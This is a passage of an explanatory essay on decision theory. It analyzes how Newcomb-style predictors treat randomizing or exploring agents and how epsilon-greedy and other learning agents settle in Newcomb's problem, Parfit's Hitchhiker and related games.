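| Explores 1% of the time by design | Depends on "consciously" | Empty | Empty |
| Means to take one box but slips 1% of the time | Probably full | Probably full | Empty |

### The drop at certainty

For an agent that randomizes by design, using a draw the predictor can't foresee, the zero-tolerance rule sets q to 1 at p = 1 and to 0 at every other p. The expected payoff in Newcomb's problem is

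M if p = 1, and K(1 − p) otherwise.

An agent that explores by taking both boxes 1% of the time, and otherwise takes one, expects $10. An agent that always takes both gets $1,000. The explorer earns less because its opaque box is empty and it usually leaves the $1,000 behind. An agent that won't take one box with certainty therefore does best by always taking both.

Exploring less often doesn't help. The next table compares what exploration costs, relative to always taking one box, under the zero-tolerance and proportional rules.

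| ε | Expected payoff, zero tolerance | Loss, zero tolerance | Loss, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100.00 | $999,900.00 | $99,900.00 |
| 1% | $10.00 | $999,990.00 | $9,990.00 |
| 0.1% | $1.00 | $999,999.00 | $999.00 |
| 0.01% | $0.10 | $999,999.90 | $99.90 |

Under zero tolerance, the loss is M − Kε. It grows slightly as ε shrinks, because the agent takes the thousand less often, and disappears only when ε is exactly zero.

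*Embedded Agency* (2019), an article about agents that are part of the world they reason about, warns that exploration can mislead an agent when taking an action at random has different results from taking it reliably. Under zero tolerance, this difference is about as large as it can be. A program that explores finds nothing in the opaque box even when it takes one box, while a program that reliably takes one box finds a million dollars there.

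The hitchhiker's expected payoff is

L − c if p = 1, and 0 otherwise.

A hitchhiker who explores at any nonzero rate stays in the desert, just like one who always refuses to pay. Parfit's Hitchhiker has no equivalent of the clear box in Newcomb's problem, so the explorer doesn't get even the $10.

The usual statements of Parfit's Hitchhiker have no counterpart to Nozick's clause, but one could read it into them. In *newcombs paradox*, a summary on the educational website Brilliant, the driver offers a ride only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will keep her promise to pay. If her choice depends on a random draw, a driver who thinks she will probably pay has arguably not predicted that she *will*, and so would drive on. The usual condition for filling the opaque box can be read the same way, and Nozick's clause would then only spell out what happens when the predictor has no definite action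 to predict. The wording doesn't require this reading, since people often predict things they consider only 99% likely.

### What the clause achieves

One commenter on *Cheating Omega* cited Nozick's endnote against the narrator's plan to flip two coins. Under the endnote's clause, the plan has a total expected payoff of $250, the amount the narrator had hoped to gain on top of the million.

The clause also restores a choice between two acts. Any p strictly between 0 and 1 pays less than p = 0, so the only serious options are to take one box for certain and get M, or to take both for certain and get K. Evidential and causal decision theory then disagree exactly as they do about agents that can't randomize.

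The proportional rule in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* achieves the same two things without a special penalty, so a defender of the clause needs another reason to prefer it. One possible reason is that the clause protects the predictor's record, which people who flip two coins would spoil under both the most-likely-action rule and the proportional rule. Nozick's being predicts that such people will randomize, which is true however the coins land, so it can keep a perfect record without being able to foresee the coin flips. This works only if people count "will randomize" as a prediction. An observer who compared the contents of the box with what each person took would, three times out of four, see a one-boxer with an empty box, and might call that a mistake.

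In other problems, a clause like Nozick's can leave an agent with no stable choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which an agent who follows causal decision theory loses money in expectation. In a game of this kind, a seller puts money only in the boxes that she predicts a buyer won't take. Some versions of causal decision theory require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to the agent after settling on it. A buyer who settles on one of two boxes expects the money to be in the other, so that choice isn't ratifiable. Picking between them with a fair coin can be ratifiable, because neither box then looks better than the other.

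If the seller leaves both boxes empty for anyone who randomizes, no choice is ratifiable. A buyer who settles on flipping the coin would rather buy nothing, and a buyer who settles on buying nothing expects both boxes to be full and would rather buy one. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because a causal agent that settles on taking both boxes still prefers to take both, whatever it expects to find in the opaque one.

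### Is the clause arbitrary?

Neal calls the clause against randomizing an unmotivated restriction on how people may choose. He compares it with a rule that the predictor leaves the box empty if the person does any mathematics involving logarithms while deliberating. Everyone would find that rule odd, and Neal finds it similarly odd to forbid a method of choosing that people commonly use in games. He also considers it uncontroversial that the predictor may randomize.

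The comparison works well for the phone number, because a person who adds up its digits is no harder to predict than one who calculates a logarithm. The predictor has no evident reason to object to either. A coin flip that the predictor can't foresee is different, because it stops the predictor from reliably predicting the choice and violates Neal's own requirement of equal reliability for both actions. That is a reason for a clause about unforeseeable coins, but Nozick's clause also applies to the colour of the next object, which the predictor may be able to foresee.

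Neal doesn't think much depends on this, because the usual arguments lead people to prefer either one box or two, and someone who is indifferent can pick without using an explicitly random method. But under the most-likely-action rule, people have a reason to randomize, since it can gain them up to $500. Neal is also writing about human beings, whereas an ε-greedy program makes its random draw regardless of which argument its ratings favour.

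Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's Problem* attributes the coin-flip clause to Newcomb and objects that it "violates algorithm-independence". On this view, an agent's payoff should depend on what the agent does, not on the procedure it uses to decide. Otherwise one could invent a problem that favours any procedure, however foolish, by paying only the agents that use it. The entry instead proposes an Omega that can predict coin flips.

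Someone could raise a weaker form of this objection against every rule that depends on p, since two agents may both take one box today and still receive different amounts because one had p = 1 and the other had p = 0.99. But these rules, including the requirement that p be exactly 1, at least treat any two agents with the same p alike, and the rule in Nozick's endnote does not. The person whose hand slips and the program that explores both have p = 0.99. If the program counts as randomizing consciously, it expects $10 while the person expects $1,000,010, so the program would gain $1,000,000 by making its exploration look accidental.

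### What if nobody is certain to cooperate?

Requiring p = 1 removes this unequal treatment, but it may be impossible to meet. In the replies to *Cheating Omega*, one commenter argued that "1 is not a probability". Even an agent that can read its own source code can't be sure that no outside force will alter its choice. The commenter concluded that the best strategy against such an Omega is to take both boxes.

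The conclusion follows if Omega applies the requirement literally. Omega then leaves the opaque box empty for everyone, and only the $1,000 remains. An agent that intends to take one box, but has a one-in-a-million chance of taking both by accident, expects a tenth of a cent. An agent that intends to take both, and errs equally rarely, expects almost exactly $1,000. Evidential decision theory would therefore recommend taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does, and the two theories would no longer disagree about Newcomb's problem.

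However, an agent should take both boxes only if it is very confident that Omega is this literal. Suppose it thinks there is a probability s that Omega will treat it as certain to take one box if it tries to be. Trying is worth about s × M, compared with K for taking both boxes, so the agent should try whenever s is above K/M, or 0.1%.

The simplest repair is to allow a small tolerance. The commenter who proposed the requirement fell back on a threshold of 99.95%, which lets an agent get the million as long as its accidents are rarer than one in 2,000. Someone in the same exchange also suggested that Omega remove a fraction of the million equal to the probability of two-boxing, which is the share version of the proportional rule. The reply was that this would be a different game.

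Nozick's own wording needs neither repair, because his predictor penalizes only conscious randomization. People who die before choosing, or whose hands slip, haven't consciously randomized anything, so they avoid the penalty. The drawback is that the predictor treats some agents with the same p differently.

### How often must the predictor catch a randomizer?

So far the predictor has always noticed when an agent randomizes. Suppose instead that it notices with probability d, and that it judges the agents it misses by their most likely action. An agent whose p is between one half and 1 then expects

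(1 − d)M + K(1 − p).

Always taking one box is worth M, so randomizing is worth more only if d is less than K(1 − p)/M. This limit rises toward K/(2M), or 0.05%, as p falls toward one half. If the predictor catches more than one randomizer in 2,000, no mixture is worth more than always taking one box.

An even smaller chance of being caught is enough to deter an agent that randomizes less. For the program with ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The program gains only $10 on average from exploring, but if caught, it loses the same million dollars as an agent that takes both boxes nearly half the time.

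A single earlier observation would be enough. Suppose the predictor has watched the agent choose once before, and leaves the box empty if the agent took both boxes on that occasion. It then catches an agent that explores at rate ε with probability ε. This is 1,000 times the limit for that agent, which is εK/M. (The agent finds a full box with probability p, so this predictor is in effect following the proportional rule.)

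A predictor can also mistake a reliable one-boxer for a randomizer. Let f be the probability that it does. The one-boxer then expects (1 − f)M, and an agent with p just above one half does better only if d − f is less than 0.05%. Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the two rates, so a predictor that withholds the million from one agent in ten, regardless of how they choose, deters nobody. If f is 0.1%, false alarms cost a reliable one-boxer an expected $1,000, which is twice as much as anyone could gain by randomizing.

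These limits are low because the million is much larger than the thousand. Neal notes that some philosophers state the problem with M only 100 or 10 times K. The predictor would then have to catch 0.5% or 5% of randomizers to deter all of them, assuming no false alarms.

The hitchhiker's limit is c/(2L − c), which comes from setting (1 − d)(L − c/2) equal to L − c. When the ride saves a life worth $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, this is again about 0.05%. The limit is much higher when the ride only spares someone a night in the desert. If that ride is worth $1,500 and costs $1,000, a hitchhiker who is barely more likely to pay than not gains almost $1,000 on average when the driver doesn't notice, compared with $500 for one who always pays. The driver would have to catch at least half of the hitchhikers who try this to make it unprofitable.

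## What changes if the predictor foresees the random draw, or only runs trial simulations?

So far, the predictor has known p, the agent's probability of cooperating, but not the outcome of the agent's random draw. Some predictors could also work out the draw in advance. Others might be unable to read p, and could only run copies of the agent to see what the copies do.

### Foreseeable and private randomness

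Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the procedure and the seed can compute the whole sequence. Likewise, a predictor that has a phone number can foresee the sum of its digits.

Randomness is private when the predictor can't foresee the result, though it may know the probabilities. Whether a source is private depends on the predictor as well as the source. Neal imagines a predictor that measures a person's brain in great detail and simulates their deliberation. It would have to simulate the room too, since a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation might change the decision. It might then also accurately simulate any coin the person flips there, which an ordinary observer couldn't foresee.

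Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a person this well. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and he expects that some people would often choose differently from their simulations. Programs are easier to simulate because digital computers are designed so that their states can be copied. If the program's surroundings are also artificial, a predictor can run a copy in the same surroundings on a faster computer and see the choice before the original makes it. The predictor can foresee the choices of an ε-greedy program this way if the program uses a seeded random number generator, but not if it takes its random numbers from a quantum device outside the computer.

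A predictor can therefore be perfect only if the agent is deterministic or if the predictor has access to the agent's random bits.

The same distinction appears in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), which studies a player who can give up some payoff to simulate an opponent's robot before playing against it. Pure-strategy simulation reveals which action the robot will take, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probabilities. If the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a player using pure-strategy simulation wins every game, but mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help.

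### Rewarding the result of the draw

Under outcome prediction, the predictor foresees the result of the draw and responds to the action itself. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p and finds the million there. Otherwise it takes both boxes and gets only the thousand. Its expected payoff is

pM + (1 − p)K,

which is also what it expects under the proportional rule. At ε = 1% this is $990,010.

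The two rules give the same average payoff but allow different outcomes. Under the proportional rule, the agent's draw and the predictor's are independent, so an agent that randomizes sometimes gets $1,001,000 and sometimes nothing. Neither happens under outcome prediction. The averages agree because the agent's winnings are the sum of what it gets from each box. On average, the opaque box contributes pM and the clear box contributes (1 − p)K, whether or not the two draws are linked.

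The hitchhiker's payoff isn't a sum of this kind, because the hitchhiker pays only if rescued. The next table gives the probability of each case for a hitchhiker with p = 0.99.

| What happens | Hitchhiker's payoff | Proportional rule | Outcome prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, then pays | $999,000 | 98.01% | 99% |
| Rescued, then refuses | $1,000,000 | 0.99% | 0% |
| Left in the desert | $0 | 1% | 1% |
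| Expected payoff | | $989,019.90 | $989,010.00 |

A driver who foresees the draw never rescues anyone who is going to refuse. The hitchhiker's expected payoff is therefore

p(L − c),

compared with pL − p²c under the proportional rule. The difference, p(1 − p)c, is the money that hitchhikers save by refusing to pay after a rescue. It comes to only $9.90 here.

Whether the predictor foresees the draw matters much more when the ride is worth little. For the $1,500 ride that costs $1,000, the best plan under the proportional rule was to pay with probability p = 0.75. Under outcome prediction, the expected payoff is $500 times p, so the best plan is to pay for certain. Randomizing also no longer makes the $800 ride worth having, because every rescue leaves the hitchhiker $200 worse off.

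### How foresight supports trust

Kovařík and colleagues analyze a game that closely resembles Parfit's Hitchhiker. Alice can lend Bob $100,000 for an investment that will make $40,000. Bob acts through a robot, which either splits the profit evenly with her or steals the loan. For $2,000, Alice can simulate the robot before she decides.

Suppose first that Alice learns only the robot's probabilities. Once she has paid $2,000 for the simulation, she gains on average by lending if the robot cooperates more than 100/120 (about 83.3%) of the time. Bob has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more often than that. At that rate he expects about $33,300 from the loan, compared with $20,000 from a robot that always cooperates. But then Alice makes almost nothing from lending and can't recover the $2,000. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and in the only equilibrium Kovařík and colleagues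 find, she refuses to lend.

If Alice can foresee the draw, she lends only when the robot won't steal. If she always checked, any chance of theft would reduce Bob's expected $20,000. But she won't always check, because inspecting a robot that never steals isn't worth $2,000. The game has an equilibrium in which she checks 80% of the time and Bob's robot steals 2% of the time. Alice then expects $17,600 and Bob $20,000, so both do better than without the loan.

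The comparison depends on Alice having just two options, to lend or to refuse. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a version in which she can lend on safer but less profitable terms. Bob must then keep his robot's cooperation rate above about 88.3% to get the full loan, and learning the probabilities can be enough to benefit both of them.

### Running the agent once, or three times

Now take a predictor that can't foresee the draw or read p, but can run a copy of the agent with fresh random numbers. If it runs one copy and acts on the result, it is following the proportional rule. (If it used the agent's own random numbers for the run, it would be making an outcome prediction.)

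A more careful predictor could run several copies and go by the majority. It needs fresh random numbers for each run, since otherwise the copies would all do the same thing. Neal analyses the case of three runs, in which the predictor fills the box if at least two copies take one box. There are three ways for exactly two copies to do so, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three do so with probability p³. The predictor therefore fills the box with probability

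q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.99, q is 0.999702, so the agent expects $999,712. Exploring costs it $288, compared with $9,990 when the predictor runs only one copy. The cost is lower because the box is now empty only if at least two of the three copies explore, which has a probability of roughly 3ε², or about 0.03%.

This probability depends on the square of ε, so if an agent halves its exploration rate, it earns half as much from the clear box on average, but its risk of an empty opaque box falls to about a quarter. The expected gain and loss balance when ε is about one in 3,000. At lower rates, exploring earns the agent more on average than never exploring.

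To find the best rate, Neal sets the derivative of the expected payoff, qM + (1 − p)K, to zero. This gives

6p(1 − p)M = K.

At the usual stakes, the solution with the highest payoff is p = 0.999833306, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 games, for an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08. Neal concedes that the extra eight cents may seem underwhelming, but it is enough to show that randomizing can beat always taking one box.

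The gain is approximately K²/(12M), so it is larger when the two sums are closer together. If the opaque box holds only $10,000, the best exploration rate is about 1.7%, which would gain the agent $8.43. Exploring 1% of the time would gain it $7.02.

At the usual stakes, a hitchhiker whose driver runs three copies is in nearly the same position. At p = 0.99 the expected payoff is about $998,712, and the best plan again beats certain payment by about eight cents. For the $1,500 ride, the best p is 0.75, as under the proportional rule, but the expected payoff is now $632.81.

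### Adding more runs

The more simulations the predictor runs, the more likely the majority is to match the agent's most likely action. The table shows how an agent fares in Newcomb's problem when the predictor follows the majority. The last column gives the gain from using the best p instead of always taking one box.

| Number of runs | Expected payoff at ε = 1% | Best p | Gain at the best p |
|---|---|---|---|
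| 1 | $990,010.00 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 | $999,712.00 | 0.9998 | $0.08 |
| 5 | $1,000,000.15 | 0.994 | $3.87 |
| 101 | $1,000,010.00 | 0.703 | $287 |
| 1,001 | $1,000,010.00 | 0.571 | $426 |
| Reads p, most-likely-action rule | $1,000,010.00 | Just above 0.5 | Almost $500 |

Five runs are enough for the agent with ε = 1% to finish 15 cents above break-even. The best p moves toward one half more slowly. Even with 1,001 runs, an agent with p = 0.51 would face an empty box about a quarter of the time, because a majority of the copies would two-box by chance.

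The predictor can't reproduce the most-likely-action rule exactly, however many copies of the agent it runs. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show that if a predictor takes N independent samples of the agent's action, its response must be a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, of degree at most N and with no negative coefficients. With enough samples, it can come as close as it likes to any rule under which the response varies continuously with p, but not to a rule that jumps, as the most-likely-action rule does.

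A predictor that only runs N trial simulations can't follow the most-likely-action rule, any other threshold rule or the zero-tolerance rule, because under each of them the predictor's response changes abruptly at some value of p. An agent with p = 0.99 has some chance of taking one box in all N runs, in which case the predictor can't distinguish it from an agent that always takes one box. It also has some chance of taking both boxes in every run.

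Suppose the predictor tries to enforce zero tolerance anyway, by filling the box only if every simulated copy takes one box. Then the chance that the box is full, q, is p to the power N, where N is the number of runs. With 100 runs, an agent that explores 1% of the time expects $366,042, compared with $10 under true zero tolerance. One that explores 0.01% of the time expects about $990,049. For small ε, the loss is roughly N times the loss under the proportional rule, so exploring less helps, unlike under true zero tolerance.

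Sampling also guarantees that some value of p is best for the agent, because with a finite number of runs the payoff has no jumps as p varies and so reaches a maximum. The most-likely-action rule doesn't guarantee this if a tie leaves the box empty.

A predictor with the agent's source code may not need to sample. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it could run a single simulation and compute the probability of each action directly when the program reaches its random draw. It would then know p and could follow any rule it chose. The limits on sampling apply to predictors that can only watch what the copies do.

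### What if the agent might be one of the copies?

Neal analyzes the three runs with a person as the agent, and he drops the assumption that the agent fixes p before the prediction. He assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious, so someone deliberating about the boxes can't tell whether they are the real person or a simulation the predictor is running. He also assumes that the simulated person wants the real one to do well.

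If the predictor runs one simulation, the person deciding is equally likely to be real or simulated. A real person loses K by taking one box instead of two, while a simulated person gains M for the real one by doing so. On average, one-boxing is better by (M − K)/2, or $499,500. Causal decision theory recommends one box even to someone who is only now deciding, because their choice may cause the box to be filled.

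With three simulations, the chance of being the real person is one in four. A simulated person's choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) if each takes one box with probability p. The advantage of taking one box is then

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p)M − (1/4)K.

The person should take one box more often if this advantage is positive and less often if it is negative. It is zero at p = 0.999833306, the same value that Neal found by maximizing the payoff from outside. He adds that this p is stable, because the advantage is negative at a slightly higher p and positive at a slightly lower one, so the person would move back toward it.

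Evidential and causal decision theory agree here. The person assumes that the other copies use the same p, so the result of their own draw gives them no further evidence about what the others will do. Neal thinks that some arguments for one-boxing rely on the idea that a person and their simulations necessarily make the same choice, and that this refutes it. If they always made the same choice, the person could gain nothing by randomizing.

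But the calculation has a second stable point, at p = 0. If all the other copies are certain to take both boxes, no single copy can change the majority, so each does best by taking both as well. The real person then gets $1,000. Taking both is also best for each copy whenever p is below about 0.00017. With only one simulation, this second stable point doesn't exist, because that simulation always decides what goes in the box. Someone who compares whole plans in advance also avoids it, since p = 0.9998 is worth more than p = 0.

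Cooper and colleagues describe a similar trap in an example where randomizing gains more than a few cents. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea can think of each of Theodora's decisions as the result of three simulations of Dorothea. With probability 5/6, Theodora does what most of the three simulations do, and otherwise she does the opposite.

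Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Staying silent for certain and testifying for certain are each worth about 2.08 to her. The best plan is to stay silent with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. If Dorothea thinks she may be one of the simulations, she would be content to carry out this plan, but she would also be content to testify for certain or to carry out the worst plan, which is to stay silent with probability 0.36.

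Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever the predictor's response comes from a finite number of independent samples, a causal agent would be content with the best plan, provided it divides its belief in the right way between being itself and being each copy. They also show that there is at least one problem where the response jumps and no reasonable way of dividing that belief leads a causal agent to accept the best plan.

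## What can a learning agent find out by exploring under each rule?

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how the predictor responds to p, its probability of cooperating. An agent that doesn't know this could play many rounds and record each action's payoff. Exploration is meant to help the agent learn these payoffs, but in these two problems it often misleads the agent.

A simple learner could play Newcomb's problem in long blocks of rounds. Throughout each block, it takes its favourite action with probability 99% and the other with probability 1%, and the predictor reads these probabilities before every round. At the end of the block, the learner makes the action with the higher average payoff its favourite for the next block.

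### Two-boxing looks $1,000 better

Within a block p stays the same, so q, the probability of a full box, does too. If the predictor responds to p and not to the draw, the opaque box is full equally often whether the learner takes one box or both. One-boxing then averages qM and two-boxing averages qM + K. The difference is K under every rule except outcome prediction, where the predictor foresees the draw.

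| Rule | One box, p = 0.99 | Both boxes, p = 0.99 | One box, p = 0.01 | Both boxes, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely action | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Proportional | $990,000 | $991,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Zero tolerance | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Outcome prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Under the most-likely-action rule, a learner that starts out favouring one-boxing finds at the end of the first block that two-boxing paid more, so it switches. The predictor then leaves the box empty, and the learner's expected winnings fall from $1,000,010 a round to $990. In the next block, one-boxing averages $0 and two-boxing $1,000, so the learner has no reason to switch back. Both comparisons are accurate, but the learner wrongly assumes that the box will stay full after it changes its favourite.

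Under the proportional rule the learner drifts the same way, but much more slowly, because the contents of the box vary randomly. Over N rounds, the typical error in the difference between the two averages is about M/√N, regardless of the exploration rate. It takes a million rounds for this error to shrink to $1,000, the difference the learner is trying to detect. In shorter blocks, which action the learner favours is often a matter of chance. In the variant where the predictor puts in a fraction p of the million, the contents don't vary randomly, so a single exploration is enough.

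A learner that keeps exploring under zero tolerance never sees a full box, so it has no evidence from experience that the opaque box could hold a million dollars. Under outcome prediction, the learner needs to try each action only once to compare M with K and learn to take one box.

### A learner that remembers every round

Many learning programs don't work in blocks, and this makes a surprisingly large difference. They keep a running average of each action's payoff over all past rounds and switch their preferred action as soon as another has a higher average.

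Suppose such a learner starts with one-boxing under the most-likely-action rule and first explores in round 100. It gets $1,001,000, so two-boxing becomes its favourite. In round 101 the box is empty, and the learner almost certainly takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Two-boxing now averages $501,000 and one-boxing still averages $1,000,000, so the learner goes back to one-boxing. Each later exploration finds a full box but makes up only $1,000 of the shortfall. The learner needs 999 more explorations before two-boxing has the higher average again, which takes about 100,000 rounds.

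This learner never stops switching, but it takes one box almost 99% of the time and earns nearly as much as if it had never switched. It does well because its averages mix rounds with different values of p. Its average for taking both boxes includes the round in which its own switch lowered the payoff, so that average reflects some of the connection between its policy and the contents of the box.

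If the same learner instead begins by favouring two boxes, it never sees a full box and keeps taking both. Under the proportional rule, it can switch to one-boxing because it occasionally finds the million by luck when it explores. Under zero tolerance, the average payoffs stay at $0 for one box and $1,000 for two, whichever choice it favours at first.

### What exploration measures

*Embedded Agency* warned that taking an action at random can have different results from taking it reliably. The forum essay *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that an exploring agent can take an action either because it rates the action highest or because its exploration step called for it, and the action may be predictable in the first case but not in the second. The essay's example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if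 both cooperate. An exploring agent learns to defect even against a player that is trying to imitate it, because the imitator can't match a random defection.

Bell and colleagues describe a more everyday case. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car want to know whether it should drive cautiously or aggressively, so they have it pick a style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The experiment may well favour caution, since driving cautiously prevents accidents and takes only a little longer. But once people learn that these cars are always cautious, they may cut in front of them, and some of the benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of driving cautiously for a day, which differs from the effect of being known to drive cautiously.

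### Where can a learner settle?

Bell and colleagues proved a general result about learners that rate actions by the rewards they bring. Their version of Newcomb's problem uses the proportional rule with M = 10 and K = 5. The expected reward, 5 + 5p, is highest at p = 1, but two-boxing gives 5 more than one-boxing at every p.

They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is p = 0, under any rule that responds to p, because two-boxing is always worth K more. They prove that if a learner's policy settles, it settles on a strongly ratifiable one, provided two conditions hold. First, the learner must become greedy over time, meaning that the probability of its taking an action it rates highest approaches 1. (An ε-greedy program therefore has to reduce its exploration rate toward zero.)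 Second, if its policy settles, its ratings must approach the true values of the actions under that policy. Such a learner can't settle on one-boxing, even though one-boxing is the best policy it could have.

If a learner stops trying some actions, its ratings of them may stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues show that it can then settle only on a weakly ratifiable policy, meaning that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Every policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement, so the learner might settle on one-boxing if it stops trying two-boxing early enough. No policy with p strictly between 0 and 1 meets it, so learners of this kind can't settle on the mixtures that pay best under the most-likely-action rule or against a predictor that runs three simulations.

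Some of these results assume that rewards vary continuously with the policy, which rules out threshold and zero-tolerance predictors. Bell and colleagues use this assumption to prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists. They don't assume it in the theorem about where learners settle, but they use it to show that three standard learning methods (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) satisfy the theorem's second condition.

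That condition can fail under zero tolerance. A learner that favours one-boxing and keeps reducing ε without ever reaching zero approaches p = 1, where the box would be full, but it finds the box empty in every round. Its ratings of one-boxing and two-boxing approach $0 and $1,000, while the true values at p = 1 are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. The theorem doesn't apply to this learner, which still ends up two-boxing because $1,000 is more than nothing. Under the most-likely-action rule, or any threshold below 1, the jump is strictly between p = 0 and p = 1. The ratings therefore become correct once ε is small enough, and the theorem's conclusion holds for an ε-greedy program.

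Newcomb's problem has a strongly ratifiable policy under all of these rules, but some other problems with jumps have none, such as the one where the seller leaves both boxes empty for anyone who flips a coin. Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic in many cases, because a predictor that can't extract exact probabilities from an agent's code can still estimate them by sampling.

### Learners that never settle

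A learner may be unable to settle on a strongly ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the decision problem *Death in Damascus*, a traveller chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and dies if Death is waiting in the same city. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death picks each city with the same probability as the traveller does. Choosing the two cities with equal probability is the only strongly ratifiable policy and also the best one. But an ε-greedy learner always favours one city, so as its exploration rate falls, it can only keep switching which city it favours.

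A softmax learner, which gives higher-rated actions higher probabilities, has a better chance. A setting called the temperature determines how strongly it prefers those actions. Bell and colleagues tested such learners on a version in which surviving pays 10, meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5, and meeting Death in Damascus pays nothing. The learners reliably found the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, if the temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner moves away from the only strongly ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

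The share of rounds in which the learner takes each action may settle even if its policy never does. Bell and colleagues show that if exploration fades out and these shares settle, any actions that keep a positive share must do equally well when each is used as a fixed policy. One-boxing and two-boxing don't do equally well, so in Newcomb's problem the learner ends up taking one of them almost all the time. Their results don't establish that it has to be two-boxing. This is consistent with the learner with running averages, which keeps switching favourites but still one-boxes in nearly every round.

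### The hitchhiker learns in town

A hitchhiker who dies in the desert can't learn from it, so suppose that a night there is survivable but $1,000,000 worse than being rescued. The learner chooses in town and rates paying and refusing by what happens there. Paying leaves it with $999,000 and refusing with $1,000,000. Refusing looks better by c = $1,000, and neither payoff varies by chance, so a single refusal is enough to switch the learner's preference from paying to refusing.

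| Driver's rule | Rescued while it favours paying | Rescued while it favours refusing | What it sees in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely action | Always | Never | Refusing pays $1,000 more |
| Proportional | 99% of rounds | 1% of rounds | Refusing pays $1,000 more |
| Zero tolerance | Never | Never | Nothing |
| Outcome prediction | 99% of rounds | 1% of rounds | Only itself paying |

Under the most-likely-action rule, the learner reaches town every time until its first refusal. From then on it favours refusing, and the driver never stops for it again. Running averages don't help, because a hitchhiker left in the desert neither pays nor refuses, so neither rating changes. The learner keeps rating refusal at $1,000,000 while earning nothing. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the empty box lowered the rating of two-boxing as soon as the learner switched to it.

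Under the proportional rule, the driver still rescues the learner at rate ε, or once in a hundred rounds. The learner then usually refuses to pay, and again finds that refusing leaves it with more money. Its expected payoff falls from about $989,020 a round to about $10,000. Under zero tolerance, the learner never reached town, so its ratings stay at its initial guesses.

Under outcome prediction, the learner came to cooperate in Newcomb's problem, but it learns very little in Parfit's Hitchhiker. The driver stops only when the learner's random draw will make it pay, so the learner never observes itself refusing, and its estimate of what refusing is worth stays at its initial guess. If that guess is below $999,000, the learner keeps paying and does well. If the guess is $1,000,000, the amount it would in fact get by refusing in town, it favours refusing and reaches town only once in a hundred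 rounds, when its draw makes it pay.

### Stuck exploration

An agent can also explore without randomizing, by deciding to try something different at the next opportunity. If the driver predicts perfectly, the agent can be left with that decision forever and never carry it out. Suppose a hitchhiker who has always paid decides to refuse just once, the next time it is in town. The driver foresees the refusal and drives on. Because the hitchhiker didn't reach town, it still plans to refuse in the next round, and the driver passes it by again. This is called stuck exploration, where the plan to refuse keeps the agent out of the only situation in which it could refuse.

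One remedy is to make exploration depend on the round number. The agent might plan to refuse to pay if it is in town in round 1,000, or use a pseudorandom function of the round number to decide when to explore. The driver leaves it in the desert in round 1,000, but the plan no longer applies in round 1,001, so the rescues resume. The agent now loses one rescue each time it explores, instead of all of them.

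The agent still doesn't learn what happens when it refuses in town, since it pays every time it gets there. It could learn more by comparing its schedule with its nights in the desert, because it is left there exactly when the schedule tells it to refuse. An agent that treats its own plans as evidence about the world could conclude that the driver is predicting it. An agent whose model of the world doesn't include its own decision-making would notice something odd, but it couldn't directly identify the cause.

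In versions where the desert is fatal, an agent left there has no later rounds in which to learn from what happened. *Musings on Exploration*, a forum essay, objects to built-in exploration mainly because it can cause irreversible harm, as when an agent launches a nuclear arsenal to see what happens. It says an agent should explore only when it believes both that the action won't lead to an irreversible trap and that the information will be worth more than the immediate loss. One commenter suggested that an agent facing a problem only once could simulate simpler agents like itself in the same position and learn from their explorations, so that few of the agents would have to come to harm.

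### A bridge that punishes exploration

*Musings on Exploration* also discusses Troll Bridge, which resembles the zero-tolerance rule. Crossing a bridge is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0.5. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses as an exploration step. An agent that initially underrates crossing will cross only to explore. The bridge blows up each time, so the agent settles on staying put, although it could cross safely by choice.

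The troll is more lenient than a zero-tolerance predictor because it punishes only the rounds in which the agent explores. An agent that already favours crossing therefore usually gets across.

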